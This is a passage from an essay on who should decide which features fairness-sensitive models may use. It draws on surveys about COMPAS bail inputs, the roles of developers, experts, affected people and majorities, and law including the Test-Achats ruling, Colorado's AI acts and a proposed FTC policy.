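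| May the model use it? | The answers above, and a view of what is fair | Nobody has special expertise, though some people know more about the effects | Lawmakers first, then whoever uses the model within the law |

Many features raise no dispute about whether a model should be allowed to use them. If the metal marker on an X-ray has nothing to do with pneumonia at a new hospital, the feature that detects it can be removed without a vote. Decisions about fairness matter most when a feature is real evidence but people object to its use. The people making those decisions first need to know how much accuracy the feature adds, because that may affect whether they allow it.

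### Ten inputs to a bail tool

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans which inputs a model may use. The sample included 196 crowd workers and 380 people from a survey firm that matched them to the census. Respondents read that Florida judges were using a program to help decide which defendants to release on bail. The program was COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of further crime. For each of ten inputs, respondents saw a sample question from the tool and rated how fair it was to use that input on a seven-point scale. None of the inputs was race or sex.

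The table gives the crowd workers' answers for eight of the inputs, in percent.

| Input | Fair | Neutral | Unfair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95 | 3 | 3 | 0.78 |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Substance abuse | 68 | 7 | 24 | 0.28 |
| Personality | 46 | 10 | 44 | 0.14 |
| Attitudes to crime | 40 | 9 | 51 | 0.15 |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30 | 7 | 64 | 0.25 |
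| Criminal history of family and friends | 26 | 7 | 67 | 0.27 |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21 | 8 | 71 | 0.29 |

The last column is

agreement = 1 − H / log 3, where H = −Σ p log p

and p is the share of people who gave each of the three answers. It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if they split evenly. The census-matched respondents ranked the inputs similarly but agreed less.

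Respondents also rated each input on eight properties, including whether it was relevant, reliable, private or a matter of choice, whether it could cause someone to break bail, and whether it could result from membership of a protected group. Agreement was lowest on causal questions, staying below 0.5 for every input and below 0.2 on whether an input resulted from group membership or would harm protected groups. Several definitions of "spurious" start from a causal graph, which these respondents would have found hard to agree on.

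Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then trained one simple model to use a person's ratings of an input's properties to predict whether that person would call the input fair. It was right about 88% of the time for the crowd workers and 87% for the others. Always guessing "fair" would have been right for 57% of the crowd workers' judgments, by our calculation from the study's counts. The researchers conclude that people reason from the properties to fairness in much the same way, and disagree mainly about which properties an input has. If so, better evidence about those properties could settle many disputes.

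That conclusion is probably too hopeful. Each extra point of relevance multiplied the odds of a "fair" judgment by 2.47, compared with 1.29 for the next strongest property. But a relevance rating can already contain a moral judgment. Someone may call a defendant's friends irrelevant because they think nobody should stay in jail for the company they keep. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did find that asking about fairness barely changed how people rated the properties, but the ratings could still reflect views about fairness that people held before anyone asked.

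### Politics and experience

Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked 329 Americans similar questions in December 2021 (*Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*). Respondents rated how fair it was to use each of eight inputs, and considered age, gender and race unfair. Each step on a five-point scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative" went with a fairness rating about 0.24 points higher, or roughly one point between the extremes. But people of all political views ranked the inputs in nearly the same order. A politically mixed panel might therefore agree on which features to remove first but disagree on how many to remove.

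About 15% of the respondents, or roughly 48 people, had attended a bail hearing. They rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.82 points lower than others did, and the use of juvenile misdemeanours 0.70 points lower. The sample is small, and the difference doesn't show that attending a hearing changed their minds. It is still a reason to consult people who have seen such decisions up close, because they may know something about juvenile records that others don't.

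The setting seems to matter less than one might expect. The same paper describes a 2021 study by Albach and Wright in which judgments were mostly consistent across bail, child protection, hospital resources, insurance, loans and unemployment aid. Pierson found that women were less likely than men to favour using gender in a tool that recommends courses to students. Respondents in all of these studies judged inputs with plain names. They might find it much harder to judge a latent that responds partly to cocaine use and partly to race.

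### Developers and domain experts

Developers have a strong practical claim to this authority because they can run the tests and are present when the decision has to be made. Marks and colleagues inspected 67 latents for one small classifier, so no committee or court could examine every latent in every model.

The usual objection to letting developers decide is that they have an interest in the answer. They may want to release a product quickly, and they often choose both the feature to remove and the score that measures success. If the developer gives them access, outsiders can check what a latent represents and how removing it affects errors, but they can't as easily check the developer's private view of what is fair. Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), who study how to define fairness mathematically, argue that practitioners should not make such judgments "in a vacuum", without examining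 whether they reflect the views of the people involved. Under this argument, developers could still apply a standard that others have set.

Domain experts know things that developers and the public can't be expected to know. A doctor can explain why fever is good evidence of influenza, or why an empty family history may be less reassuring for one patient than for another. But medical experts also produced the race adjustment in kidney tests, which critics can cite as a reason not to defer to them. Medical researchers also exposed the adjustment's problems, which they could do because the formula was published.

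One reason to limit experts' authority is that they can understand a disease without knowing how many false alarms are worth one earlier diagnosis. Patients live with both false alarms and late diagnoses, so a doctor's preference between them should not automatically override the patient's.

### The people a model judges

Defendants, patients and job applicants are harmed by a model's mistakes, and they may notice problems that its builders miss. Their stake in the outcome may also bias them. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues cite an experiment in which crowd workers considered an algorithm less fair when it gave them a bad result. But developers and employers have interests too, and nobody treats that as a reason to exclude them from the discussion.

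The people a model affects may also disagree among themselves. When employers could no longer ask about criminal records, applicants with a record could benefit, while black applicants without one lost a way to prove they had none, so no single representative could speak for both groups. It is also unclear who counts as affected, since a decision about bail matters to possible victims of crime as well as to defendants.

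Legislators disagree, and people still accept their decisions because the legislature follows a fair procedure. Disagreement among affected people is a reason to hear several of them and to record what each stands to lose. It also suggests that they should have a right to be heard and to appeal, but that no subgroup should have a veto. Finding affected people takes work. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues looked for people with relevant experience, and still fewer than 15% of their respondents had been to a bail hearing.

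### Majorities

A public vote or survey has the advantage that everyone counts equally. Yaghini and colleagues show how answers from the public could become a formal rule. Each participant answered 55 questions about hypothetical defendants. They identified attributes that can't justify unequal outcomes, which Yaghini and colleagues call circumstances, c. They also chose which of two defendants deserved leniency more, and which benefited more from the program's decision. From these choices, the researchers estimated each defendant's desert d and benefit u. A policy is fair by that participant's standard if

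F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d)

for all circumstances c and c′, where F is the distribution of benefits. In words, people who deserve the same have the same prospects whatever their circumstances. Equalized odds is the special case in which desert is the true outcome, circumstance is the person's group and benefit is the model's prediction.

These participants wanted fairness to take account of race, gender, age and criminal history, whereas respondents in the 2021 survey thought it unfair for a bail tool to use race. The findings need not conflict, since someone may want a program to ignore race but still want a judge to consider what a defendant has lived through. But anyone who turns public opinion into a rule can strongly influence the result by how they word the question. Yaghini and colleagues do not endorse settling moral dilemmas by the average opinion of ordinary people.

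A more serious objection is that a majority may permit inputs that act as unfair proxies for membership in a minority. In the 2018 survey, respondents' beliefs about whether an input resulted from group membership or would harm protected groups had no significant effect on their judgments. They did reject the safety of a defendant's neighbourhood and the records of family and friends, both of which could easily act as proxies. But they seem to have done so mainly for other reasons, such as relevance, so they might have accepted a proxy that looked relevant.

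The best reply is to let majorities decide only within limits. Laws against discrimination already forbid employers from rejecting people because of race, even if their customers would approve. A public panel could decide whether a bail tool may use a defendant's personality, while courts enforced the limits on race and its proxies. Judges would still have to decide what counts as a proxy, which philosophers and lawyers have not settled.

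### Language models as judges

Language models can process thousands of latents quickly, and researchers already use them to label what latents represent. The models can also compare a feature with a written rule and flag conflicts, such as when a reward model favours sycophancy but the developer's constitution discourages it.

AI models are less reliable judges of when a difference between groups matters. When Zhang and colleagues tested models on recruitment questions, most treated differences between groups as relevant far too often. Yaghini and colleagues went further in 2021, writing that machines lack the faculties to understand the social and ethical side of their decisions. Models have improved so much since then that this claim is a weak basis for permanently excluding them from the decision.

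Even if a language model judged spurious features very well, the question of who is entitled to decide would remain. Whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions largely controls the verdict, so a developer who hands the decision to a model has not really given it up. If a public body chose the model and published the instructions, that body would hold the authority and use the model to apply them. This seems acceptable if people can check the model's answers and overrule them.

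### How law already divides the decision

Legislatures and courts have the strongest claim to decide what a model may use, because people can vote legislators out and appeal court rulings. They are slow and can't examine individual latents, but they only need to name forbidden attributes and acceptable reasons, which others can then apply.

In 2011, after a challenge by the Belgian consumer group Test-Achats, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an exception in EU law that let countries allow different insurance premiums for men and women where statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to ignore sex when they price new policies. The ruling did not depend on any error in the statistics. It also did not list which correlated features, such as the kind of car someone drives, insurers could still use.

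American law is less settled. In 2024 Colorado passed an act requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". In his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump objected that the act "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid different effects on protected groups. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued the state. It argued that the act made developers abandon objective truth-seeking to promote Colorado's views, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the complaint in *xAI v. Weiser* (2026). The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting some discrimination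 meant to advance diversity.

The order's phrase "false results" confuses whether a prediction is accurate with which information may be used to make it. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants who look the same on paper, and 90% of one group and 80% of the other repay their loans. A model without access to group membership gives everyone an 85% chance of repaying, and 85% of all applicants do. That estimate isn't false, though it is less informative than one that used group membership. The objection would be stronger against a law that required equal approval rates regardless of risk, since a lender might then have to reject some applicants who were more likely to repay than those it accepted. The order alleged that the 2024 act required companies to embed ideological bias. Tech Policy Press notes that the act did not expressly require this, though it did require measures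 against algorithmic discrimination.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. According to the FTC's announcement, companies that distort a system's outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes could be deceiving consumers, and federal law overrides conflicting state laws. The law firm Steptoe notes that a company could comply with both federal and state law by telling users prominently that its system puts state law ahead of the accuracy they expect. A company that announces it has removed gender from a hiring model is hardly deceiving anyone, but the announcement doesn't settle whether the company should have removed gender in the first place.

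Critics disputed both the FTC's facts and its authority. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, rejected the claim that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. The evidence supports the Center, but because removing a feature can either raise or lower accuracy, the FTC's concern will sometimes be justified. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. This objection is strong against an agency that rules on what a chatbot should tell people, but much weaker against a law on which evidence a lender may use, because such a law doesn't declare anything true or false.

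By then, Colorado had already replaced its act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed in May. The privacy group EPIC says the new act drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the requirements for risk management programmes and impact assessments. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was on hold because of the suit and that the attorney general would hold a hearing on 26 October on detailed rules. So at the start of December 2026 nobody could yet rely on the new rights, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final statement.

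The new act covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It does not cover content moderation, so it would not apply to a model that flags comments for containing the word "gay". If an automated tool contributes to a bad outcome, the company using it has 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language. The person affected can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, have access to the main factors behind the output and have the power to overrule the tool.

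These rights concern one person's case. An applicant could correct a wrong job title but not a prediction or score, and the act creates no procedure for challenging the model's use of a feature. Within the limits of other discrimination laws, the act mostly lets companies decide which features their models use and requires them to tell people more about the results.

### Recording and contesting a removal

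Whoever has the authority to decide, others can check how they use it only if someone records what happened. Researchers and legislators have tried parts of such a procedure.

| Procedure | What people have tried | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A written reason for each removed feature | Singla and Feizi collected crowd workers' reasons and released them | A reason that the developer has to defend |
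| A named ground | Researchers explain in general why they object to shortcuts | A ground for each removal |
| Effects by group, before and after | Studies of cancer risk, X-rays and hiring | A routine check before every release |
| An independent second labeller | Neuhaus and colleagues had a second person check the features that the first had marked | Two people who judge every candidate separately |
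| A route of appeal | Colorado's act provides for human review from January 2027 | An appeal about the feature itself |

The record should include the reason for removing a feature, because the reason determines what evidence could overturn the decision. If a hospital removes the paediatrics latent because it will not predict performance elsewhere, a trial elsewhere could prove the hospital wrong. The same trial would not settle the matter if the hospital's reason was that using the latent would be unfair to women. The record should also include what the latent responded to in tests, who judged it, and how the ranking changed for men and women after the removal.

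Developers might see which removals help their product and then invent respectable reasons for them. They could reduce this risk by writing down the acceptable grounds for removal before they measure its effects. A second labeller would also help, provided they work separately and see the features the first labeller wanted to keep as well as those marked for removal. Both labellers should record what a feature represents separately from whether to remove it. Someone outside the development team should then settle disagreements about removal.

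A full record for every latent would be impractical in a large model. Developers could keep detailed records for features that relate to protected groups or noticeably change a group's error rate, and short ones for the rest. They could still fail to recognise a proxy, and many small removals can add up to a large change, so they should also measure the combined effect of all the removals on each group.

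Colorado's new act could supply some of this information. It requires developers to tell the companies that use their tools about updates likely to materially affect the outputs, including changes to a model's parameters. Developers and these companies must both keep records for at least three years. Removing an important feature would probably count as such an update, but the act doesn't require anyone to explain why a feature was unacceptable. It also lets companies withhold trade secrets if they disclose that they are withholding something. An independent auditor with confidential access could check the reasons without publishing the model's details.

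Anyone harmed by the use or removal of a feature should be able to appeal. A female paediatric surgeon might challenge a tool that scores paediatric surgeons lower, while another surgeon might object that removing the feature would hide ten years of relevant experience. Some appeals would succeed only because circumstances had changed. For example, if hospitals began to collect complete family histories, a decision to keep race in a cancer model would need to be reconsidered. The record of each decision should therefore include a review date.
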